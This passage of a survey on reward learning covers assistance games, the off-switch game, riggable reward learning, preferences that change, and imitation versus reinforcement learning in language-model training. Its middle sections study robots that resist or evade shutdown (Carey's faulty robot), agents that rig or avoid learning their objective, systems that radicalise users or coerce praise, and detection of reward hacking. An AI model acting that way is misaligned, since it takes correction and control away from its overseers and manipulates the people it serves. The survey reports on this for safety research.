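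The result is less clear when the dynamics change. A clone keeps pressing "move" in A after the swap, and a learner with an inferred reward may do the same. The inferred reward helps if the observer has correctly limited what the reward can depend on, or has seen demonstrations under sufficiently varied conditions. Otherwise, Villin and colleagues' results suggest that a clone may be the better choice, and it certainly takes less computation.

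When the task changes, an inferred reward helps only if the old objective still applies. Suppose the learner must now avoid certain squares on the way to the same goal. With an inferred reward, it can plan a route under the new restriction, as Lazzati and Metelli's method allows, whereas a clone cannot judge which detour is best. But if the nurses move the patient from B to A, a reward for being in B and a copied habit of going there are both out of date. Someone has to demonstrate the task with the bed in A, or tell the learner that the goal is wherever the patient is.

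## Learning the objective while acting on it

In most of the methods described so far, the learner first infers a reward from a record of behaviour, then optimises it. A learner that does both at once can look for better evidence, for example by asking a question or watching how someone reacts. But its actions can also distort the evidence or change what the person wants.

### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it has two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is rewarding and want some for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would explain the steps, point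 out where the spare coffee is, and let the robot try.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a two-player game of the same name, which others call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities after every human action, as in Bayesian IRL.

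The reward function is still fixed, because its parameter θ is set before the first step and does not change. Only the robot's belief about θ changes. As in ordinary IRL, the reward function is the person's, but here the robot earns reward from it while still learning θ.

This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In one example, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human considered only the first step, they would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, for a reward of 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the first reward falls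 by 0.02 to 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which raises the second reward by 4.1 to 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards, using a robot that learned through maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good areas. The robot learned more from the instructive demonstrations on every measure, so designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that demonstrations are optimal.

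Teaching helps only if the robot interprets it correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy. One paperclip and one staple would mean that θ is exactly 0.5 if they came from the expert, but between about 0.45 and 0.55 if they came from the best teacher. The theory lets the two players agree in advance on what each action means, but nobody can program the human to follow that agreement.

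Assistance games are also hard to solve. They are equivalent to a *partially observable* MDP, in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed for an exact solution and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. For a repeated version of the game, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees. With these methods, the players' average shortfall from about 63 per cent of the best joint policy's reward vanishes over time.

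### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed, known reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't earn the reward while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the reward removes this reason.

Suppose a hospital robot is deciding whether to move a patient's bed to the window. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the patient would like this, which would be worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that the patient would hate it, worth −20. The robot can move the bed at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the patient can let it proceed or switch it off.

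move the bed at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch itself off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth most because the patient knows whether the action is good or bad and vetoes it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

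The veto has value only because it depends on what the patient wants. If the switch operated at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of −2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### When the human errs

Now suppose the patient makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the move is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

which stays above 0 until e reaches 43 per cent. The robot tolerates many mistakes here because it is very unsure itself. The table repeats the calculation for a robot that is more confident that the patient would like the move.

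| Chance that the move is good | Value of moving at once | Value of waiting if the patient never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The robot therefore defers less as it learns. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse by waiting if the patient ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for several other models of imperfect rationality.

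It can be desirable for a robot to defer less as it learns what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that always following orders is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model can use a person's orders to learn what the person wants, and it eventually obeys only the orders that further the person's goals.

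A designer can preserve deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the veto was the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

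### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot that is confident about what the patient wants behaves the same way whether it is right or wrong. If it assigns no probability to the patient hating the move, it has no reason to wait, even if the true chance is 40 per cent.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this with a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of robots, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ. These robots prefer the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human says can dissuade them. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The human gets at most 2 in the other cases, so the expected value is negative whatever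 the human does.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot is allowed to decide whether to obey, because the faulty robot calculates that disobeying is better. If engineers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting down any robot that ignores the order. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can find a route around it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should rely on one small, verified component instead of on a correct prior and a correct reward formula.

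Milli and colleagues found a milder version of the problem, in which a robot is less obedient than it should be because its model leaves out something the person cares about. The robot follows an order only if that order would be best under at least one reward it considers possible. Irrelevant features in the model make the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

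Even with correct models and a rational human, it can be best for the robot not to ask. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the human knows which version is running. Suppose that matching code is worth 3, old code on the new system is worth −1, and new code on the old system is worth −5, with all four combinations equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has and so agrees only on the new system, and the average value is 0.5. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the human can infer from a request that the code is new, and the average rises to 1.25.

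### AssistanceZero

Early experiments with assistance games used small grids and about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in Minecraft. A person builds a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The person and the assistant both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block, and −1 for each incorrect one.

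PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. It had to learn both to guess the house and to act on its guesses from the same noisy reward. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. When the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added another training signal, it built about 7 per cent of the house. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

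AssistanceZero uses one network to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A separate search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses these estimates to compare courses of action. The estimates improve as the person builds, so the assistant can start on an obvious job such as digging the foundation and leave the decorations until it knows more.

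Training an assistant also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that assumed people act nearly optimally predicted their actions badly, and models trained only to imitate people (behaviour cloning) built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined cloning with planning.

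The table compares AssistanceZero with an assistant that imitated an expert human helper. The first two columns come from simulations, and the last shows how 16 participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | Participants' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
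| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human helper | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others itself.

The experiment shows that assistance games can work with a vast number of goals, but it is weaker evidence that they outperform other ways of training assistants. The imitator learned the helper's role from only nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The simulator also had every blueprint, so it could calculate the true reward during training.

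Outside such a game, goals rarely come from a known list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the framework to goals that the assistant infers from conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the framework to decide when an assistant should ask the user what they meant. In its tests, the assistant has an imperfect model of the user, as it would in practice.

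### Steering what one learns

A learner that can affect the evidence about its goal may prefer evidence for an easy goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who can ask either parent which career to pursue and will adopt the first answer. Becoming a banker would earn a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, each measured by its own reward function. A child who wanted the higher reward would therefore ask whichever parent was more likely to recommend banking.

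A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy affects which reward function it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts that the agent can discover but not change determine the reward function or its probabilities. The same child's learning process can be riggable, uninfluenceable, or in between, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Learning process |
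|---|---|
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor, and the child knows this | Riggable: the child picks a career by picking a parent |
| Each says banker or doctor with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable: either choice gives a 50 per cent chance of each career, but when the parents disagree, the choice decides |
| They always agree, and both careers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent reveals the same fact |

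In the riggable case, suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. The child therefore maximises the reward it ends up with by taking an action that both reward functions penalise.

The agent may also avoid learning the objective. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that could ask a parent which career to pursue, or go straight to a banker's money or a doctor's stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent took the money without asking. Until it asked, the rules treated both careers as equally likely, so the money was worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have revealed the doctor's reward, under which the agent earned −0.1.

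Making a process unriggable doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal is a Black win if it plays White and a White win if it plays Black. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program now only has to lose, which is much easier.

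The proposed remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a piece of paper in an hour's time has an incentive to write the note itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched it on, because a forged note is no evidence of what the person would have written. But someone has to define this hypothetical situation precisely, and the agent has to estimate what would have happened in it. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that almost any learning process is riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs.

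An ideal assistance game is uninfluenceable, because θ is fixed before the robot acts. By Bayes' rule, a robot with a correct model can't expect its own actions to shift its belief in a particular direction. This protection fails if the robot's model of the person is wrong. For example, a robot that mistakes a frightened "yes" for a free choice will learn the wrong θ.

### Preferences that change

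So far θ itself has stayed fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their *dynamic-reward MDP*, θ represents a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the dynamics give the probability of the next θ as well as the next state:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the earlier work on regret, an adversary changes the rewards regardless of what benefits the learner, whereas here the learner can change them in its own favor.

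In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Before he sees any, Bob rates each step of this at −100. After the first step he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further step at +100. Three steps earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 0, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have this kind of objective.

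Earlier, adding an animal's hunger to the state turned a changing reward into a fixed one. Adding Bob's opinions to the state would also give a fixed function, but it would not settle whether to judge the outcome by his original preferences or his later ones. No policy is optimal under both, because Bob at first wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and later wants it always to show them.

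Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | How it scores a course of events | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | Every step by the preferences at the end | Ignores everything the person wanted before |
| Initial | Every step by the preferences at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
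| Natural shifts | By the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on these, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system must leave preferences to develop as they would have without it | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic | One step ahead only | Allows quick manipulation, and makes the system less capable |
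| Privileged | By one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Allows only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as high as inaction, and picks an efficient one | Often only inaction qualifies |

The initial objective can fail even though it gives no credit for satisfying new preferences. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he would by then rate each step at −10. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps him one. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is.

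Changing the planning horizon does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but it may use clickbait, which attracts a click now and loses the user's trust later. With a longer horizon, the system can account for that lost trust, but it also has time to benefit from slow manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues think there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. The same mathematics could describe both radicalisation and successful therapy, so we can't use it alone to determine which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

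Later work tries to limit influence instead of ruling it out. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to a user's past preferences will become steadily less suitable as the user and society change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. Both caps measure the shift against how the person would have developed under some baseline policy. A cap would slow the radicalisation of Bob, but it would also slow a good teacher, because it limits the size of a shift regardless of its direction.

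### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human data. They propose that a neural network could produce the agents' rewards by combining the many measurable signals the world already supplies, such as costs, exam results and heart rates, to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the combination. Steven Byrnes quotes the proposal at length in his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

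Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the goal on the upper level and measured signals on the lower. The design resembles Sorg, Lewis and Singh's method of adjusting a reward under an unchanging objective. It is attractive in practice because a little feedback can guide a great deal of independent learning. If the fitness agent overvalues steps and the user gets sore knees, the user's complaint reduces the weight on steps. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports two further arguments for safety, that agents in the real world could learn to notice unintended consequences and that slow real-world tests such as medical trials would limit the pace of progress. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he does not claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research.

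Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but thinks this plan would make it dangerous. A sufficiently capable fitness agent could force its user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to threaten the user into praising it. He compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

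He supports this with examples, not a proof, and in those examples the agent can overpower or deceive its user. He accepts that engineers can test today's agents, switch them off if they misbehave, and correct the reward. He expects this to work until agents can plan well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on the same kind of correction, so it is most convincing for agents that can't yet interfere with that correction.

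Treating feedback as evidence of what the user wants, as in an assistance game, would remove part of the incentive that worries Byrnes. Praise obtained by threats counts as success if praise is the goal, but it is weak evidence of what the user wants. The robot would still need a good enough model of the user to tell sincere praise from coerced praise. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others for their own sake. He has been trying to work out how, and says nobody knows yet.

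## Imitation, learned rewards and fixed checks in language-model training

Developers of large language models use imitation, learned rewards and rewards fixed in advance, often on the same model. They first train the model to predict ordinary text, then to imitate good answers. They then train it on its own answers, using scores from a reward model or a checking program.

### Text as a Markov decision process

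A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are known and trivial, because an action only adds its token to the end of the text. They also cannot change, unlike the dynamics in the two-room example, which the electrician rewired.

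A language model cannot delete a token it has written, so Swamy and colleagues doubt that the usual argument for practice, that a learner learns to recover from its mistakes, carries over directly to text. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can partly get around this by writing that a step was wrong and trying another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning in this MDP. Developers collect prompts with good answers and minimise the log loss on every token of those answers. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that pretraining on large collections of text is also imitation. Developers don't always want a model to repeat claims as often as people make them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example that a model should be able to recognise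 a misconception held by half of all people, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a check as a reward fixed in advance. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, give the usual objective:

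expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The reference model is normally the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

The check can give partial credit. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used a card game in which the player combines four numbers into a formula that equals 24. Their program gave 5 points for a correct formula, 1 for a formula that used the right numbers but did not equal 24, −2 for the wrong numbers and −3 for invalid syntax.

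A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 when two of eight answers are correct, but only 0.58 when six are. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The training signal therefore depends on the current policy even when the reward function never changes.

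### Direct preference optimisation

Where no program can check the answer, RLHF infers a reward from people's comparisons, much as IRL infers one from demonstrations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also infers a reward from comparisons, but without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, with an unknown reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Its best policy is

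π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves the *implicit reward*

r̂(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

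which anyone with both models can compute. DPO adjusts the language model itself until its implicit rewards predict the recorded choices.

To predict a 73 per cent preference, the implicit rewards must differ by 1. With β = 0.1, this means training must multiply the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by about 22,000. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the other answer's probability stays the same, each token needs to become only about 10.5 per cent more probable.

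Comparisons determine the reward only up to a function of the prompt. This is the same ambiguity as the "one free number for every state" in entropy-regularised IRL, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. It does not harm training, but it makes r̂ unusable for comparing answers to different prompts.

DPO keeps the assumption that the raters share one fixed reward. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and was at least as good at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

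### Why a separate reward model can still help

DPO raises the question of what a separate reward model adds. A reward model trained on the same comparisons contains no information that the comparisons lack, and sampling answers from the policy adds no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model produce the same policy if training is exact and the reward model and policy can represent the same rewards.

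In practice, the online route did better than the offline one. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using DPO for both routes so that any difference could not come from the optimiser. The offline route trained directly on the recorded comparisons. For the online route, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries per prompt, and used the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online route's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whatever fraction of the data they used.

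Their explanation is that recognising a good answer can be simpler than producing one. A learner can judge a path through a maze by checking that it reaches the goal and crosses no wall, but to walk the maze it must know the right direction in every square. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the simpler judgement, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are good by that judgement. Ng and Russell's case for IRL over cloning also relied on the reward being simpler than the policy.

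Swamy and colleagues tested this on tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the online route gained about 1 point at most. It gained nothing when the reward counted the words a summary shared, in order, with a human-written reference, because a judge would need to know the reference and could then copy it out. Both results fit the explanation, but these tasks differ from ordinary summarising in other ways. For instance, two words leave little room for one summary to be much better than another.

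Further support comes from the finding that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger reward models did. This may not hold elsewhere, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that larger reward models generally produced better policies.

### Whether copying memorises and practice generalises

The best-known comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. One task was the card game, with jack, queen and king all worth 10 in training and 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was street navigation, with compass directions in training and words such as "left" and "slightly right" in the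 test. They also changed the pictures by switching the colour of the suits or moving from New York to other cities.

| Change in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, with images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
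| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Every score rose with reinforcement learning and fell with further SFT. But reinforcement learning failed when it started from the base model, whose rambling answers the checker could not parse, and it could not restore the performance of a model that had already received too much SFT. Its gains also depended on the checker's replies. It raised the text-only card score by 5.99 points with ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.48 with one.

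Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After SFT, a Qwen model solved 98 per cent of the familiar Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the four moves. When the prompt gave the new names but the program still accepted only the old ones, it solved 93 per cent. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instructions, which had never varied in training.

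When Lin and colleagues varied the names in the training data and added written reasoning, the model solved 97 to 100 per cent of puzzles with unfamiliar names, compared with 55 to 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. On larger Sokoban grids with two boxes, it solved 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent after reinforcement learning. The Sokoban comparison is a weak test of reinforcement learning because it rewarded the model for matching an expert's move. On card games with five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning did better with one of the two models, at 37 per cent compared with 23 per cent.

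Hou and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT on different amounts of data. Their reinforcement learning run generated eight answers per mathematics problem, whereas the usual SFT comparison uses one. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on non-mathematical reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse. SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as the reinforcement learning run had produced, came close to that score. When about 98,000 incorrect answers were added to match the run's total, SFT matched reinforcement learning's score, perhaps because many wrong answers contain correct steps.

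The source of the answers also affected the results. At the full size, the best mixture took 90 per cent of its answers from the reinforcement-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger model, and SFT on this mixture beat reinforcement learning on average. The average scores combine very different results on individual tests. In the experiment with one answer per problem, SFT on the reinforcement-trained model's answers scored 58.0 on a planning test, where reinforcement learning scored 50.1, but 19.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, where reinforcement learning scored 45.7.

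Stopping too early can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Scores in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting level. After eight passes through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent. The score reached only 46.8 per cent when the model was trained for the same number of steps in smaller batches, with one pass through the data. Weaker models gained little and mainly copied the length of the reasoning. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, after producing reasoning that justified doing so.

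Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that when SFT and reinforcement learning reached the same level on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. This divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71 per cent in language models. Reinforcement learning stays close to the old model because it trains on answers that model already gives. In the digit experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the old model's own output.

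These results are evidence against the claim that imitation can only teach a model to memorise. Much depends on which answers the model imitates. But Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and Hou and colleagues took most of their best mixture from such a model, so producing those demonstrations still required a reward.

### On-policy distillation

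In distillation, a *student* model learns from a *teacher*, usually a stronger model. The simplest version is SFT on the teacher's answers, in which case the student never trains on text of its own. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is an early account of the alternative, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token. In the most common form, which *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes, the training signal for a token is

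advantage = log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

with both probabilities calculated from the student's text so far. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write it there. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the advantage is 1.1. If they are equal, it is 0.

As in DAgger, the states come from the learner and the judgements from the expert. But DAgger's expert supplies the right action, while this teacher only rates the action the student took. *ActionOPD* (2026), which trains agents that use software tools, is closer to DAgger because it raises the probability of the teacher's own action in the situations the student has reached. It doesn't need the teacher's token probabilities, so it works even when developers can see only the teacher's answers. It raised the average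 score on four benchmarks by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points over the base model in every configuration tested.

The teacher is a fixed standard, but the signal shrinks as the student approaches it, much like the reward in GAIL. According to *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), matching the teacher over whole answers is a reinforcement learning problem with log-probability ratios as rewards. The token-by-token version is short-sighted because it compares the two models at each point separately and ignores how a token affects what follows. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) identifies the same weakness in agents, where the teacher's score for each token does not take into account how the episode ends. If the teacher gives a high score to a step that later causes the task to fail, the signal does not correct it, but a check on the outcome would.

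The method's advantage is that it needs no check. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it to ordinary text, which has no correct answer. The student continues a passage for up to 512 tokens, and a frozen teacher scores the continuation.

### Inferring rewards from text and from trained models

Demonstrations of good writing can also serve as evidence for a reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted an IRL method called inverse soft Q-learning, and showed that it amounts to cloning with one extra term:

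loss = −log π(a | s) + λ [ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′) ]²

When λ = 0, this objective is SFT. Up to scale, the expression in brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for a policy π and a value function v. The extra term therefore selects small rewards from the many that fit, as Ng and Russell's penalty did. It also links the choice of each token to the value of the text that follows.

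On models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, the method matched or slightly beat SFT on summaries, translation and school mathematics, and produced more varied answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues didn't know the true reward, so they compared the inferred one with standard measures of quality. When the method also trained on some of the model's own text, the rank correlation between the two reached 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. For rewards extracted from cloned models, it was close to 0 on all three tasks. The inferred rewards therefore contain information about quality, though not much for mathematics.

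Later work applies IRL to written reasoning, mostly for problems without an automatic check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to distinguish expert answers from the policy's while the policy learns to write answers like the expert's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial IRL to score the reasoning itself. *rePIRL* (2026) also learns rewards for intermediate steps from expert solutions and tests them on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks.

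IRL can also show what training has done to a finished model. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) proposes a controlled test, in which researchers train a model with a known reward against toxic language, infer a reward from its behaviour, and compare the two. *IR³* (2026), which aims to detect reward hacking, compares a model before and after RLHF. It assumes that

new probability = old probability × exp(R/β) / Z

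which is the equation behind DPO, now used to find the reward behind a policy. A network sees one answer from the new model among several from the old one, and learns to score the new model's answer highest.

The method infers a reward that explains the change in behaviour, which may not be the reward the developers used. It cannot detect a loophole in the training reward if the policy never found it. The equation also assumes that training reached the optimum, so if training stopped early, the inferred reward would be weaker than the real one.

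### Reward models that change during training

Several methods from 2026 update the reward model along with the policy. One reason is that a fixed reward can stop distinguishing between answers as the policy improves, which reduces the GRPO advantages to 0. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) pauses policy training when most answers to a prompt keep receiving similar scores. It then trains the model that writes the grading criteria, and returns to the policy once the criteria stop improving. The criteria became more specific and easier to verify, and the advantages collapsed less often.

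Other methods use a fixed check on final outcomes to correct the learned reward as it changes. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model to score the evidence that a policy extracts from long documents, and retrains the reward model on judgements consistent with the outcome. *RLAnything* (2026) trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts, and proves that the training objective makes the reward model better at predicting outcomes.

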